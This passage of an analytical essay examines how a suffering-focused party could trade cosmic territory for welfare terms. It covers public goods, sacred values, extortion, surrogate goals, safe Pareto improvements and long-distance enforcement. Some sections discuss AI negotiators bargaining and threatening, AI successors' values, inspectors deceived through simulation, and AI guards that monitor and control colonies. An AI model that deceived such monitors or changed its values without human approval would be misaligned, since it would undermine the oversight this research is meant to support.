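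A suffering minimiser is unusually well placed to trade territory for concessions because it needs so little for itself. When it gives away a galaxy, it cares only about what the new owner will do there, which the terms can cover. It can also offer each group the resources that group wants. In Tomasik's example, paperclip makers need planets with iron and carbon, while people who run happy simulations need stars for energy, so it could give the planets to the first group and the stars to the second.

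The party may have something else to trade. Tomasik imagines staples designed with room for paperclips inside them. The staple makers could then demand more than their usual share of resources and offer to include some paperclips, leaving both sides better off. A suffering minimiser has even more room in its region, and could let other parties build libraries, monuments or painless minds there in return for better terms elsewhere.

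Whether the party can get other owners to comply by giving them territory depends on how much they lose by complying. Suppose that complying uses up a fraction *k* of an owner's resources, and that owners want as many resources as possible. In the share-and-density model, the other owners start with 1 − *p* of the universe. If the party gives them everything and they comply, they end up with 1 − *k*, which is more than they started with if *k* is less than *p*.

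A party with 5 percent of the universe has a billion galaxies. If its terms reduce the value of the other parties' share by 1 percent, it has to give them about 190 million of those galaxies to compensate. If the terms remove 90 percent of the suffering and the party keeps the rest of its territory empty, 9.6 units of suffering remain out of the original 100, compared with 95 if the universe were divided without these terms.

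When *k* is greater than *p*, the party can trade territory for terms in only *p*/*k* of the universe, a fraction that includes the territory it gives away.

| Party's share | Terms cost 0.4% | Terms cost 1% | Terms cost 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | Whole universe | Whole universe | Whole universe |
| 1% | Whole universe | Whole universe | 10% of it |
| 0.1% | 25% of it | 10% of it | 1% of it |

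A party with little power therefore has little to trade. With a 0.1 percent share, it would leave nine-tenths of the universe without protection even if the terms used only 1 percent of the owners' resources. It should still trade, because keeping a galaxy empty prevents only one galaxy's worth of suffering. Trading that galaxy for terms that use 1 percent of the owners' resources would secure them in 100 galaxies, and if they remove 90 percent of the suffering there, the trade prevents 90 galaxies' worth. For a pure suffering minimiser, the trade is worthwhile whenever the terms reduce suffering by a larger percentage than they reduce the owners' resources.

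These are the lowest prices that owners could accept. Some would hold out for a share of the gain, as the ecologists did. Others may not want payment in galaxies, because someone who already has the life they want near Earth gains nothing from a distant galaxy. They might still sell their own claims to somebody who would benefit from one.

The party may also pay for things that would have happened anyway. Ord calls this a problem of counterfactual trust. In his example, Victoria has to trust that Paul wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, and even Paul can't be sure. He thinks this is a big obstacle to moral trade, and contracts don't help much. It makes the cheapest terms especially hard to price. If painless software costs next to nothing, an owner with even slight concern for suffering might install it without payment, but would have good reason not to admit this.

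Payments can also encourage bad behaviour. Ord gives the example of someone who starts eating meat hoping that others will pay him to stop. An owner might adopt software that involves suffering for the same reason, which comes close to extortion. Ord doubts that this could make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they strongly believed the offers did more harm than good.

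### Owners who always want more

In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill are optimistic that even if most people care little about the welfare of digital minds, a minority could bargain for large improvements, as long as these require few resources. But they expect smaller gains when the main parties all have values that are linear in resources, so that twice as many galaxies are always twice as good.

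An owner like this has a use for every galaxy. Tomasik points out that some egoists may want only a single immortal copy of themselves, or a few more as backups. They might happily accept strict limits everywhere else in return for a guarantee of this. Someone who wants to fill every galaxy with bliss would need compensation for all the bliss that the terms prevented. If the most efficient blissful minds occasionally suffered, and painless ones produced 10 percent less bliss, a party with 5 percent of the universe could compensate for the change in only half of the universe.

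Forethought's essay on moral public goods illustrates the limit on what parties with linear values can gain from compromise. Suppose two such parties own a galaxy each and find a compromise that gives both of them 99.999 percent of what they could want from both galaxies. Each party's gain would still be only about twofold. A hundredfold gain would require a compromise that was close to ideal for 100 different value systems at once.

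The limit affects the two sides of a welfare deal differently. A suffering minimiser with 5 percent of the universe might prevent 90 percent of the suffering instead of 5 percent, an eighteenfold improvement. The other owners together can't gain more than the territory they receive, which would raise their holdings from 95 percent of the universe to at most 100 percent. If the minimiser had only 1 percent, the other owners would gain at most about 1 percent, and negotiating and monitoring the deal might use that up.

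### Sharing the cost

The party would need to give up much less if other people contributed. Most people seem to dislike suffering, even if they wouldn't give up much of their own territory to prevent it elsewhere. When an owner in a distant galaxy stops running painful software, everyone who minded the suffering gets what they wanted, whether or not they contributed. This makes preventing suffering a moral public good, meaning that many people want it for moral reasons and nobody can exclude them from the benefit.

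As Forethought notes, the economist Milton Friedman described the problem in 1962. The sight of poverty distressed him, and he benefited from its relief just as much if someone else paid for it. In *moral public goods*, the post that gave the problem its name, Paul Christiano imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. The nobles care enough about the peasants to prefer that all nobles give to them, but no single noble's gift does enough good, by that noble's own standards, to be worth the cost.

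Forethought models the same problem on a larger scale, with 10 billion people who share $100 trillion. They can buy three things, each at $1 a unit. "Basics" are goods such as food and shelter, which matter less the more a person has. "Self-sims" are simulations of oneself, or something else that only the buyer values. "Consensium" is whatever everyone values, wherever it is. Person *i*'s utility is

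√*x*ᵢ + 0.025*y*ᵢ + (5 × 10<sup>−12</sup>)*g*,

where *x*ᵢ is what the person spends on basics, *y*ᵢ is what they spend on self-sims, and *g* is what everyone together spends on consensium. A dollar of self-sims is therefore worth 5 billion times as much to the buyer as a dollar of consensium.

| Who decides | Basics | Self-sims | Consensium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One person who owns everything | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
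| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Someone acting alone spends $400 on basics, because beyond that another dollar of basics adds less utility than a dollar of self-sims. The other $9,600 goes to self-sims, because a dollar of consensium adds almost nothing. If everyone agrees to act together, everyone else matches each dollar a person gives to consensium. Together these dollars buy 10 billion units, which add 0.05 to the person's utility, twice as much as a dollar of self-sims. Everyone then spends $100 on basics and the rest on consensium. Each person's utility rises from 260 to 505, even though they all care vastly more about themselves than about consensium.

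This result is hopeful for the suffering-focused party. It suggests that people only slightly concerned about suffering could end up spending nearly everything on preventing it, if enough of them shared that concern and could act together. In the model, this would take more than 5 billion people. With 4 billion, a dollar from each would add only 0.02 to each person's utility, less than spending it on self-sims would, so they would spend nothing on the shared good.

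But people may agree to fund something else. Forethought's examples of consensium are pleasure and happy civilisations, which are worth nothing to an absolute negative utilitarian and could do harm if some of the new minds suffered. People might also agree on severe punishment for wrongdoers. Smaller groups may prefer to fund goods that matter mainly to them. Forethought gives the example of a billion nationalists who each value a dollar spent on their nation 100 times as much as a dollar spent on the good that all 10 billion people share. They get ten times as much value by cooperating only with one another. Similarly, people who sympathise mainly with minds like their own might pay to protect those minds and leave out insects and unfamiliar software.

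### Why people would not pay voluntarily

Everyone in the model would prefer that the others paid. If one person kept their $10,000 while everybody else contributed, they would enjoy almost as much consensium and also have their self-sims, for a utility of about 755 instead of 505. This is free-riding, and if everyone does it, nobody pays for the shared good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes cases in which people must contribute resources from cases in which they must accept a constraint. Welfare terms could involve both, since each owner might hope that the others would fund the scheme and do without painful software.

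Forethought at first expected advanced AI to solve this problem by making contracts cheap and reliable, but now doubts it. In the obvious contract, people promise to pay only if enough others sign. If everyone must sign, one person can block the contract by refusing, but if only 90 percent must sign, people are tempted to leave the signing to others.

The essay considers 1,000 people who each value a dollar spent on the shared good at one cent. If at least 900 sign the contract, every signer pays $1. With exactly 900 signers, the $900 spent is worth $9 to each person, signer or not. Your signature gains you $8 if exactly 899 others sign, because the contract would have failed without you. If 900 or more others sign, you have wasted a dollar by signing.

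People are indifferent between signing and not signing when these two possibilities balance, which happens if each person signs with about 89.5 percent probability. The contract then succeeds only about a third of the time. Alternatively, nobody may sign, because nobody expects the others to.

Larger populations can do better or much worse than smaller ones, depending on how much people care about the shared good. With 100 million people who value it at 0.1 percent of their own spending, the contract succeeds 99 percent of the time. If they value it at 0.001 percent, the contract succeeds only 0.001 percent of the time, even though success would give each person a benefit worth $900 for a $1 payment.

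Forethought considers several improvements, including a small payment to signers if the contract fails, and finds that none removes the temptation to free-ride. Repeated rounds, in which people can see who paid before, might work better, but the essay explores them less. Technology could make free-riding easier. Someone who expects to be asked for money could alter their own mind to stop caring about the shared good, and the organisers would then have no reason to include them. This would be especially bad for a suffering minimiser, because owners who stopped caring about suffering to avoid paying might also stop preventing it in their own regions.

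The essay concludes that taxes are the best available method, and Christiano likewise considers force essential to how states feed the hungry. Taxes require a government with authority over people who would rather not pay, and there might be no such government if a bare split made every region independent. The suffering-focused party therefore has reason to ask for a common tax, or a rule that binds all owners, in the same agreement that draws the borders.

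Forethought also describes evidential cooperation in large worlds, a way around free-riding that needs no government. If the universe is big enough, it may contain huge numbers of agents who reason much as you do. Whether you pay for something you all value or free-ride is then evidence of what they will do. This could motivate even a dictator to pay, but only one who accepts this way of making decisions and believes that enough distant agents reason similarly.

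### When acting together changes nothing

The $99 trillion result depends on people giving more when their money does more good, and many people don't. Forethought observes that when people learn that some charities do far more good per dollar, they rarely start giving a much larger part of their income. They behave as if they had set aside a fixed share for good causes. If everyone in the model gave 2 percent regardless of what it achieved, the shared good would get $2 trillion with or without coordination. That could still pay for welfare terms costing 1 percent of everyone's resources, but the terms would have to compete with every other good cause.

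Coordination also makes no difference if people share no moral aims, or if they agree so completely that they would fund the same things anyway. Some people may have personal wants that can be fully satisfied. They will satisfy those wants first and spend whatever is left on the shared good, and if there are too few such people, a joint agreement won't persuade them to do more.

One commenter on Christiano's post doubted that donors really want a world without extreme poverty, arguing that if they did, countries would cooperate on foreign aid much more than they do. Perhaps people give to see themselves as good, so their own gift matters more to them than the result. The commenter later admitted they had forgotten about the World Bank and hadn't known about an international target for aid. Even so, if the doubt is partly right, people who say they care about suffering may have little interest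 in a scheme that prevents it where they will never see it.

### People who refuse to trade

All these methods assume that people will bargain over things they consider right and wrong. Pelc tested this in two survey experiments in 2024 with more than 4,300 US respondents. In the first, 2,244 people imagined that they had $100 for a political cause and met someone named Taylor who wanted to give $100 to the opposing side. Both could instead give to a charity that the respondent had chosen, such as a children's hospital. Of the respondents randomly assigned to Democratic and Republican causes, 86.2 percent agreed to the deal, compared with 73 percent of those assigned to causes for and against abortion rights.

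Pelc tried to make the deal less attractive in his second experiment, which he ran in the last days of the presidential campaign with 2,139 self-identified Democrats and Republicans. He replaced the chosen charity with a programme to conserve public parks. About 83 percent still agreed, including 88 percent of moderate partisans and 78 percent of strong ones. Describing the person on the other side as strongly committed rather than moderate made almost no difference.

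The first experiment also asked respondents for their main concern about the deal. Distrust of Taylor was the most common specific answer, given by 27 percent of those who considered party donations and 23 percent of those who considered abortion. "Betraying my beliefs" was chosen by 4 percent for party donations and 12 percent for abortion. Half the respondents had first read a short explanation of how members of Congress trade votes. Reading it made people less willing to accept the deal, although Pelc had expected it to make the deal seem normal. The effect disappeared among respondents who judged actions mainly by their consequences.

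These results are encouraging for moral trade in general, but the money was imaginary, and each respondent gave up only a donation that an opponent's donation would have cancelled out anyway. An owner who accepts welfare terms gives up something of value, and the people who negotiate over galaxies may be more like the strong partisans than the moderates.

Some people hold sacred values, which they refuse to exchange for money or other ordinary goods. *Paying for Kidneys?* (Elías, Lacetera and Macis, 2019) reports a survey of 2,666 US residents about paying kidney donors. Many supported or opposed payment regardless of how many extra transplants it would make possible, while about 18 percent would come to favour it if the increase were large enough. *On the Opposition to Market Institutions on Moral Grounds* (Hauge, Kverndokk and Lange, 2024) surveys moral opposition to other voluntary markets,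 including the trade in carbon permits. A scheme in which owners accept galaxies in return for causing less suffering could provoke similar opposition from people on either side. For example, some suffering-focused people might think it wrong to reward anyone for not torturing.

Tomasik notes that people seem to become less willing to compromise when someone offers them money to give up a sacred value. They are more willing to give up one sacred value for another, so a party that wants to deal with them needs more than one kind of thing to offer. Ord suggests that a special currency, which people could spend only on moral services, might ease some of the discomfort. A deep ecologist who felt insulted by an offer of ten galaxies for a forest might still agree to create no new ecosystems if everyone else promised never to interfere with Earth's own wilderness. A party that adds up suffering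 across 20 billion galaxies would give up very little by making that promise.

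## Threats against a party that cares about every region

A party that pays owners to prevent suffering also shows them how much it minds suffering. Some owners may then threaten to cause suffering they would otherwise have no reason to cause, so that the party will pay them not to.

In their Forethought essay on compromise, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources, which she will spend on things he doesn't value. He must either give up the resources or risk the animals suffering, and in both cases he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

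A suffering minimiser with territory is an especially good target for threats. Suppose again that the party owns 5 percent of the universe, and that suffering would total 100 units if others owned everything. Another owner threatens to fill 0.1 percent of the universe with minds in agony, at 1,000 times the average density of suffering, unless the party gives up its territory. Carrying out the threat would add about 100 units, while keeping the party's whole territory empty prevents only 5. If the party considered this demand in isolation, it would therefore hand over all of its territory. The multiple of 1,000 is invented, but someone who designs minds to suffer could presumably cause far more suffering than someone whose software suffers as a by-product.

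### Extortion and fair prices

Extortion here means demanding payment for not doing something harmful that one would have no reason to do if the payer didn't exist. An owner who runs painful software because it is efficient would run it even in a universe without suffering minimisers, so if he asks for the cost of replacing it, he is asking a fair price. Alice would not mistreat animals in a universe without Bob, so demanding payment from him to refrain would be extortion.

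The test for extortion has to imagine a world without the person receiving the demand, not one without the person making it. Bob would prefer a world without Alice, but he might also prefer a world without the owner of the painful software, who isn't extorting anyone, so removing the person making the demand wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

The test is hard to apply when intentions are hidden. Suppose 19 owners hold a billion galaxies each, and the suffering-focused party holds the remaining billion. In each of the 19 regions, replacing painful software would use up resources worth 10 million galaxies. Nine of the owners don't care about suffering and would run the painful version whether or not anyone objected. The other ten dislike suffering enough to replace the software using their own resources.

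If the party could tell the owners apart, it would give the nine a total of 90 million galaxies. But the other ten can also say that they plan to run painful software, and if the party believes them, it will give away 190 million. The party can't tell them apart by their demands, because all 19 ask for the same amount in return for the same change. Offering less, such as 5 million galaxies each, doesn't help either. The nine will refuse because they would lose 10 million each by changing, and any of the ten who accept will receive galaxies for something they would have done anyway.

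Some of the ten may be bluffing, and would quietly install the painless version if the party refused. Others might run the painful version to make their claim believable, causing suffering only because the party cares about it. The party could try to discourage this by paying only for software already running when it announced its offer. But in a negotiation over galaxies that nobody has reached, no software is running yet, so the party can rely only on what the owners say they intend.

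### What executed threats could cost

An executed threat is one that somebody carries out. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that, on views that give bad things much more weight than good ones, executed threats could cancel most of the value of the future even if they take up only a small share of resources. Suppose each unit of resources spent on good things adds 1 to the value of the future, and each unit spent on an executed threat subtracts 100. If 1 unit in every 100 goes to executed threats and the rest go to good things, the good adds 99 and the bad subtracts 100. If each unit spent on threats subtracted only 10, it would take about 9 percent of resources to cancel all the good.

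The bad might count for so much because the view gives priority to suffering, or because agony takes far fewer resources to produce than anything good enough to compensate for it. Another possible reason is that the view totals goods and bads separately, and limits how good a future can be but sets no meaningful limit on how bad it can be. Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about views that set an upper limit, total goods and bads together and don't weigh bads very heavily. They think a mostly great future is likely on those views, even if people carry out some threats.

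They conclude that preventing such threats is worth serious effort, even if it takes substantial resources. They also say they have not studied the subject closely and that little has been published on it, partly because spreading the ideas could make threats more likely. Their argument therefore shows how much harm executed threats could do, but does not establish how common executed threats would be.

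Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that people with the right values may be less willing to threaten others, and so could lose most of their resources to people who make threats. A suffering minimiser would then have little left to trade for welfare terms.

Cooperation could make the problem worse. Forethought observed in 2026 that when members of a group pool their money to fund goods they all value, the group may also become easier to threaten with something they all dislike. Someone who threatens the whole group could demand part of the pool, which is far larger than any one member's funds. Forethought does not expect threats to leave such groups worse off overall by their own standards, but it warns that pooling might be bad for downside-focused members, who bear the risk of threats and get less of the benefit.

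### Refusing to pay

The simplest defence is never to give in to extortion. Carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, so an owner who is sure of a refusal has no reason to threaten.

This works only if the owner knows about the refusal in time. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AI systems that can each commit a successor to demanding 60 percent of a contested resource. If verifying the other's commitment takes time, both may commit before discovering that their demands are incompatible. Each could instead promise to back down if the other had already committed. But a rival who knew about that promise could exploit it by demanding more, so each may prefer to commit unconditionally. Similarly, a party that has committed never to give in to threats could face an owner who has committed to carrying out every threat. If they are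 in different galaxies, each could take millions of years to learn of the other's commitment.

Refusing could also be disastrous if it fails to deter a threat. Suppose the party would face ten threats if it always gave in, and would give up 50 million galaxies to settle each one. If it always refused, it would face only one threat, which the owner would carry out. Refusing would let the party keep 500 million galaxies, which spares the universe 2.5 units of suffering if they stay empty, but the executed threat might add 100 units. On these figures, a pure suffering minimiser should give in, but owners who realise this will make more than ten threats.

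The party also needs to refuse the right people. If it turned away all 19 owners in the earlier example, it would lose the nine deals worth making.

### Banning threats

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a legal system that reliably prevents threats of this kind, but they aren't convinced that everyone would agree to it or that it would last. Owners who expect to gain from threats have a reason to vote against it. Judges would also have to decide which demands were extortion, and they would know no more about an owner's intentions than the threatened party does.

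A ban on deliberate cruelty avoids some of this difficulty, because a court can forbid tormenting minds without asking why an owner does it. The ban would remove the worst threats, but an owner could still threaten to do something the agreement allows, such as creating many more minds of a kind that sometimes suffers.

### Giving threateners a harmless target

The defences so far are meant to stop people from making threats, while a surrogate goal is meant to make threats harmless if someone carries them out. The party adds to its aims, or to those of the AI system that bargains for it, a strong dislike of something that doesn't matter. Owners can then threaten to do that harmless thing instead of causing suffering.

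Suppose the party's negotiator is an AI system designed to hate seeing a certain long number carved into lifeless moons. An owner who wants 50 million galaxies can threaten either to torment minds, which would cause 10 units of suffering, or to carve the number. The negotiator gives in to either threat 30 percent of the time. If it refuses, the owner carries out the threat.

| | Tormenting minds | Carving the number |
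| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of carrying out the threat, in galaxies | 1.01 million | 1 million |
| Owner's average gain, in galaxies | 14.293 million | 14.3 million |
| Galaxies the party loses on average | 15 million | 15 million |
| Average suffering from executed threats | 7 units | 0 |

The owner does slightly better by threatening to carve the number, because that threat takes fewer resources to carry out if the negotiator refuses. The party loses as much territory as before, but nobody suffers, which is an excellent result for a party that hardly needs territory.

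The surrogate works only if the negotiator is just as likely to give in to either threat, a condition DiGiovanni calls concession equivalence. To meet it, the party only has to respond to the two threats in this way, without changing its values more broadly. An owner may doubt that the negotiator really minds about the moons. The party can compensate by choosing a surrogate that takes far fewer resources to threaten, so that the owner saves more by using it.

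A surrogate goal can't redirect threats from an owner who wants the suffering for its own sake. A sadist would gain nothing from carving numbers into moons, and might be happy to see the party refuse.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to bargaining that leaves every party better off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates the idea with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country appoints a representative to decide whether to send troops. If both send troops, they go to war and each gets −3. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1.

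The countries don't know what their representatives will decide, and war is possible. They could agree to forbid their representatives from raising an army but let them send an unarmed leader to claim the desert. They would also tell the representatives to consider a clash between two leaders as bad as a war. The representatives then face choices with the same structure as before, so they should insist or yield in the same situations. But if both insist, the countries get 1 each instead of −3. Each country's instructions apply only if the other gives matching ones, since otherwise a country could send its army against an unarmed opponent.

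Formally, a new game is a safe Pareto improvement on the original if every player is certain to get at least as much from it. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove results of this kind by assuming that representatives never choose an action that is worse than some alternative whatever the others do, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Nobody has to estimate how likely a war is or agree on a fair division of the desert.

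Under these assumptions, deciding whether a game has a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for every large game. The problem becomes much easier if the players can invent new actions and attach them to any possible result of the original game. Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that a single player can sometimes produce an improvement by changing only its own representative's instructions. This matters to a party under threat because the threatener may not want to help.

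In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) ask whether players would choose such improvements for themselves. Each player in their model submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before acting. A program can include a renegotiation step. If the programs' original demands would lead to a result worse than necessary for both players, and both programs propose the same better result, they switch to it.

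In their example, two people's AI assistants are arranging a meeting. One person gets a payoff of 3 from slot 1 and 1 from slot 2, and the other gets 1 from slot 1 and 3 from slot 2. Both get 1 from slot 3, and nothing if the assistants fail to agree. If each assistant insists on its own user's favourite slot, there is no meeting. With renegotiation, they can fall back on slot 3.

DiGiovanni and his colleagues prove that a player will always prefer some program that renegotiates, provided the player is certain that others won't punish its willingness to renegotiate and chooses renegotiation when it doesn't change the expected result. Under similar assumptions, each player is guaranteed at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where no player could do better without another doing worse. In the scheduling example, that payoff is 1. A higher payoff isn't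 guaranteed, because players may still fail to agree on anything better.

Under this guarantee, someone facing extortion does no worse than if they had given in completely. They might still lose all their galaxies, but the threatener would not create the agony. The guarantee is weaker against a sadist, since a future with torture can be efficient if somebody wants it. The model also assumes that players can read each other's programs perfectly, which real negotiators may not be able to do.

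Later work gives the parties more tools. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that rely on commitments people can verify afterwards. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) let players destroy some of their own payoff, transfer it to one another, or sign insurance-like contracts with outsiders. In their experiments, these methods did substantially better than earlier ones.

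### Why parties might opt out

Even if a safe Pareto improvement would benefit everyone, some parties might expect to gain more by refusing it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists a 2026 post that describes three obstacles: the incentive to make higher demands, signalling aggressiveness, and the problem of choosing among improvements.

People may demand more once conflict becomes less harmful, much as someone with insurance may take less care. An owner who would have asked for 50 million galaxies when refusal meant real torture might ask for 80 million when refusal means carving numbers into moons. If the party expects this, it may not want a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests that each side could show that it is making the same demands it would have made if the other side had not joined the scheme.

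That may not be enough. Someone could demand 60 percent of a resource whether or not the other side takes part, even though they would have demanded only 50 percent if they had known beforehand that it wouldn't take part. Hoping for a harmless conflict would then have made them greedier, and they would still demand 60 percent if the conflict turned out to be real. The stricter condition would rule this out, but researchers haven't settled whether it is necessary.

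A party might also opt out to look aggressive. If the others know it won't settle for a harmless substitute, they may give in sooner. Negotiators who lack detailed information about one another may judge by simple signs, such as whether someone uses these schemes, and press harder against those who do. The owners that a suffering minimiser most needs to protect itself from could see its surrogate goal as a sign of weakness.

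Finally, the parties may prefer different improvements. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two agents are negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands half of the influence, and the other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. They could agree that if talks fail, both will try to take over without the device, or they could agree to let a simulated war decide. Each might insist on the method that gave it the better chance of winning, so they would have to bargain over how to avoid the damage from failed bargaining. The guarantee that DiGiovanni and his colleagues proved solves part of this problem, because the players can secure the minimum without first agreeing on a particular improvement.

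Timing may also matter. *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans* (DiGiovanni, November 2026) raises the possibility that agents have to adopt a surrogate goal before they make any other bargaining commitments. Negotiators who already care about the moons have a reason to keep their demands moderate, because they will mind if a threat against the moons is carried out. If someone who didn't care about the moons fixed the demands in advance, that person had no such reason for moderation.

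People could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. DiGiovanni gives the example of developers who forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed all the humans, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal.

### Whether a bare split gives any protection

A secure border protects people who care only about their own region, because nobody can harm what they value without crossing it. But Alice can carry out her threat by mistreating the animals in her own region, and a split with no other terms gives nobody the right to stop her. The split may even strengthen her position, since in an open conflict she could lose the territory where she keeps the animals.

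Distance provides some protection, because Alice can't tell Bob about the threat or collect what she demands once their galaxies have lost contact. But she could make her demands long before then, and she could leave the torture to machines that would carry on after Bob had lost any chance to comply.

A party that owns little is also a less attractive target. Under a bare split, a suffering minimiser with a billion empty galaxies has what extorters want. If it had traded them all for welfare terms that banned deliberate cruelty everywhere, other owners would have little to gain by threatening it. But the minimiser would also have nothing left to offer an owner who broke the terms.

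## Checking and enforcing terms across distance and time

A party that has traded its galaxies for welfare terms depends on the other owners to keep their word. Borders are easier to enforce, because owners notice when somebody settles one of their stars and have strong reason to object. MacAskill suggests in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that star systems may be "defence-dominant", meaning much easier to hold than to conquer. If so, whoever receives a star at the start could keep it indefinitely, and a split without welfare terms might need very little enforcement.

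Welfare terms govern what happens inside a region, above all what its computers run. If an owner goes back to running software that suffers, no neighbour loses anything, and the software can't complain to anyone outside. If stars are easy to defend, the owner is also safe from anyone who finds out and wants to intervene.

### How slowly news travels

In Tomasik's imaginary congress, each galaxy in the Virgo Supercluster, a collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, sends digital copies of its representatives to the centre by radar. The supercluster is about 110 million light-years across, so a round trip from the edge, and therefore a round of talks, takes 110 million years. If the expansion of the universe left the supercluster intact for 10<sup>12</sup> years, the congress could hold roughly 10,000 rounds. Galaxies could also send new representatives before the old ones returned,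 which would allow more meetings with less news at each.

The true number is probably much lower, because the calculation leaves out the expansion of space, as Tomasik acknowledges. A comment on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, says that the Local Group, which contains the Milky Way and Andromeda, will lose contact with the rest of the universe in 100 to 150 billion years. Even if distances stayed as they are today, that would leave time for only about 900 to 1,400 rounds.

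Signal strength is a smaller problem than delay. Tomasik cites an estimate that a 22-terawatt signal could be detected 720 light-years away, and the range grows with the square root of the power. He suggests relaying messages from star to star. By the same rule, a signal sent directly across 55 million light-years would need about 130 billion terawatts, which is only 0.03 percent of the Sun's output. A civilisation that harnessed whole stars could supply that much power, but the message would still take 55 million years to arrive.

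A round of talks within the Milky Way would take about 100,000 years. Forethought cites an observation that empires have held together when messages took up to about three months, as they did by ship from England to Australia in the 19th century. A message from the rim of the Milky Way to its centre would take about 200,000 times as long.

Tomasik points out that a deal covering only the Milky Way would still matter on a cosmic scale, since the galaxy has perhaps 100 to 400 billion stars. But its supercluster has about 200 trillion, so a party that objects to suffering anywhere would have no protection around at least 99.8 percent of those stars.

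### When an owner breaks the terms

People who deal with each other repeatedly often stay honest without police. Tomasik mentions Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which the successful strategies started by cooperating and retaliated after each betrayal. Retaliation works less well when it comes millions of years late. In an example from Forethought, Earl on Earth agrees to run hedonium for Andy, who lives in the Andromeda galaxy and promises to run copies of Earl in return. Andy cheats, and Earl finds out 2 million years later. Even if Earl stops immediately, Andy has by then had 2 million years of hedonium without giving anything in return, and his other trading partners may take even longer to hear about it.

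A suffering minimiser would be in a worse position than Earl, who can stop paying, because it can't easily take back a galaxy that others have settled. It could keep some galaxies empty and hand over a few after each good report, but once it had handed over the last of them it would have nothing left to withhold. Even if it could take galaxies back, that wouldn't help the victims.

Suppose an owner at the edge of the supercluster breaks the terms the day after an inspection. The news takes 55 million years to reach the centre, and any ships sent in response take at least as long to arrive, so the victims will have suffered for at least 110 million years by then. The ships might be unable to conquer the star system, or nobody might send any. Forethought expects nearby galaxies to avoid the burden of punishing an aggressor and strengthen their own defences instead. If the breach happens after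 the galaxies have lost contact, the others will never learn of it.

### Separate regions with inspectors

Owners could each keep a separate region on condition that they admit inspectors. Tomasik suggests that the congress could transmit representatives of every faction back to each galaxy to see whether its owners were keeping their promises. He asks what would stop the owners from destroying these inspectors. The owners might have to prove at the next congress that they had left the inspectors alone, but he doubts that anyone could verify this.

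Owners could also deceive the inspectors. An inspector who travels as data has to run on a computer that the owner controls. The owner could alter the inspector's memory, or run the inspector inside a simulation of a galaxy where the terms are being kept. The inspector would then sincerely report that the owner was complying. Sending the inspector in a sealed machine would make tampering harder, but the owner could still control what the inspector saw.

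Watching from a distance doesn't solve the problem. Forethought notes that, from space, computers running hedonium would probably look much the same as computers running copies of Earl. Computers running minds in agony might look the same too.

Inspectors who did get an honest view could notice that a region's values were drifting, but they couldn't do much about it. If new discoveries showed that other kinds of systems suffer, the congress could add them to the terms. But news of the change would take 55 million years to reach the most distant owners in the supercluster, and they could ignore it.

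### A mix of factions in every region

Tomasik thinks it might work better to settle every galaxy with a balanced mix of factions. If animal welfarists and deep ecologists share a galaxy, they can watch each other and do most of their bargaining there, as if other galaxies didn't exist. They would learn of a breach much sooner and could respond to it. They could also renegotiate quickly if somebody discovered that a common kind of program suffers.

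A suffering-focused party with 5 percent of the universe would hold 5 percent of every galaxy instead of a billion galaxies of its own. It would lose little by this, but it couldn't sell its whole share, because it would need enough power in each galaxy to insist on seeing what others were running. If the terms use up 1 percent of the other owners' resources, compensating them takes about a fifth of the party's share, and it can use the rest for monitoring. A party with only 1 percent of the universe would need almost its whole share for compensation and would have almost nothing left for monitoring.

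The other danger is that the factions fight and some of them disappear. Tomasik asks whether the rest of the supercluster could verify that this had happened, and whether a police force could remedy it. The suffering-focused faction would often be the smallest, and if Buhler is right about competition, groups that tolerate suffering would tend to gain an advantage over it. It would also be close to anyone who wanted to extort something from it, so distance would not protect it.

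Values would drift in a mixed galaxy too, and the watchers might lose interest or accept bribes. But this would happen at different times in different galaxies. Suppose the terms remove 90 percent of the suffering wherever they hold, and the watchers fail in one galaxy out of ten. If there would be 100 units of suffering without any terms, 19 would remain. That is nearly twice the 10 that would remain if the terms held everywhere, but far below the 95 under a bare split.

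### One set of limits in every probe

The parties could instead agree on everything before anyone leaves. Under Tomasik's compromise payload, every probe carries the same agreed mixture of values, so no faction has its own region to cheat in. Forethought's proposal to put an AI guard on every probe is less drastic, since owners would still run their own colonies within a few universal rules.

To enforce the rules, the guard would keep a decisive advantage over everyone else in its star system. It would monitor heavy industry and the creation of new superintelligent systems, and stop any probe from leaving without a copy of the guard on board. The guard or a trusted delegate would probably need to audit people's computations. People in different star systems could also ask their guards to enforce contracts between them, which would solve Earl's problem with Andy. Forethought warns against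 sending the probes first and the guards later, because a colony might outrun or overpower a guard that arrived late.

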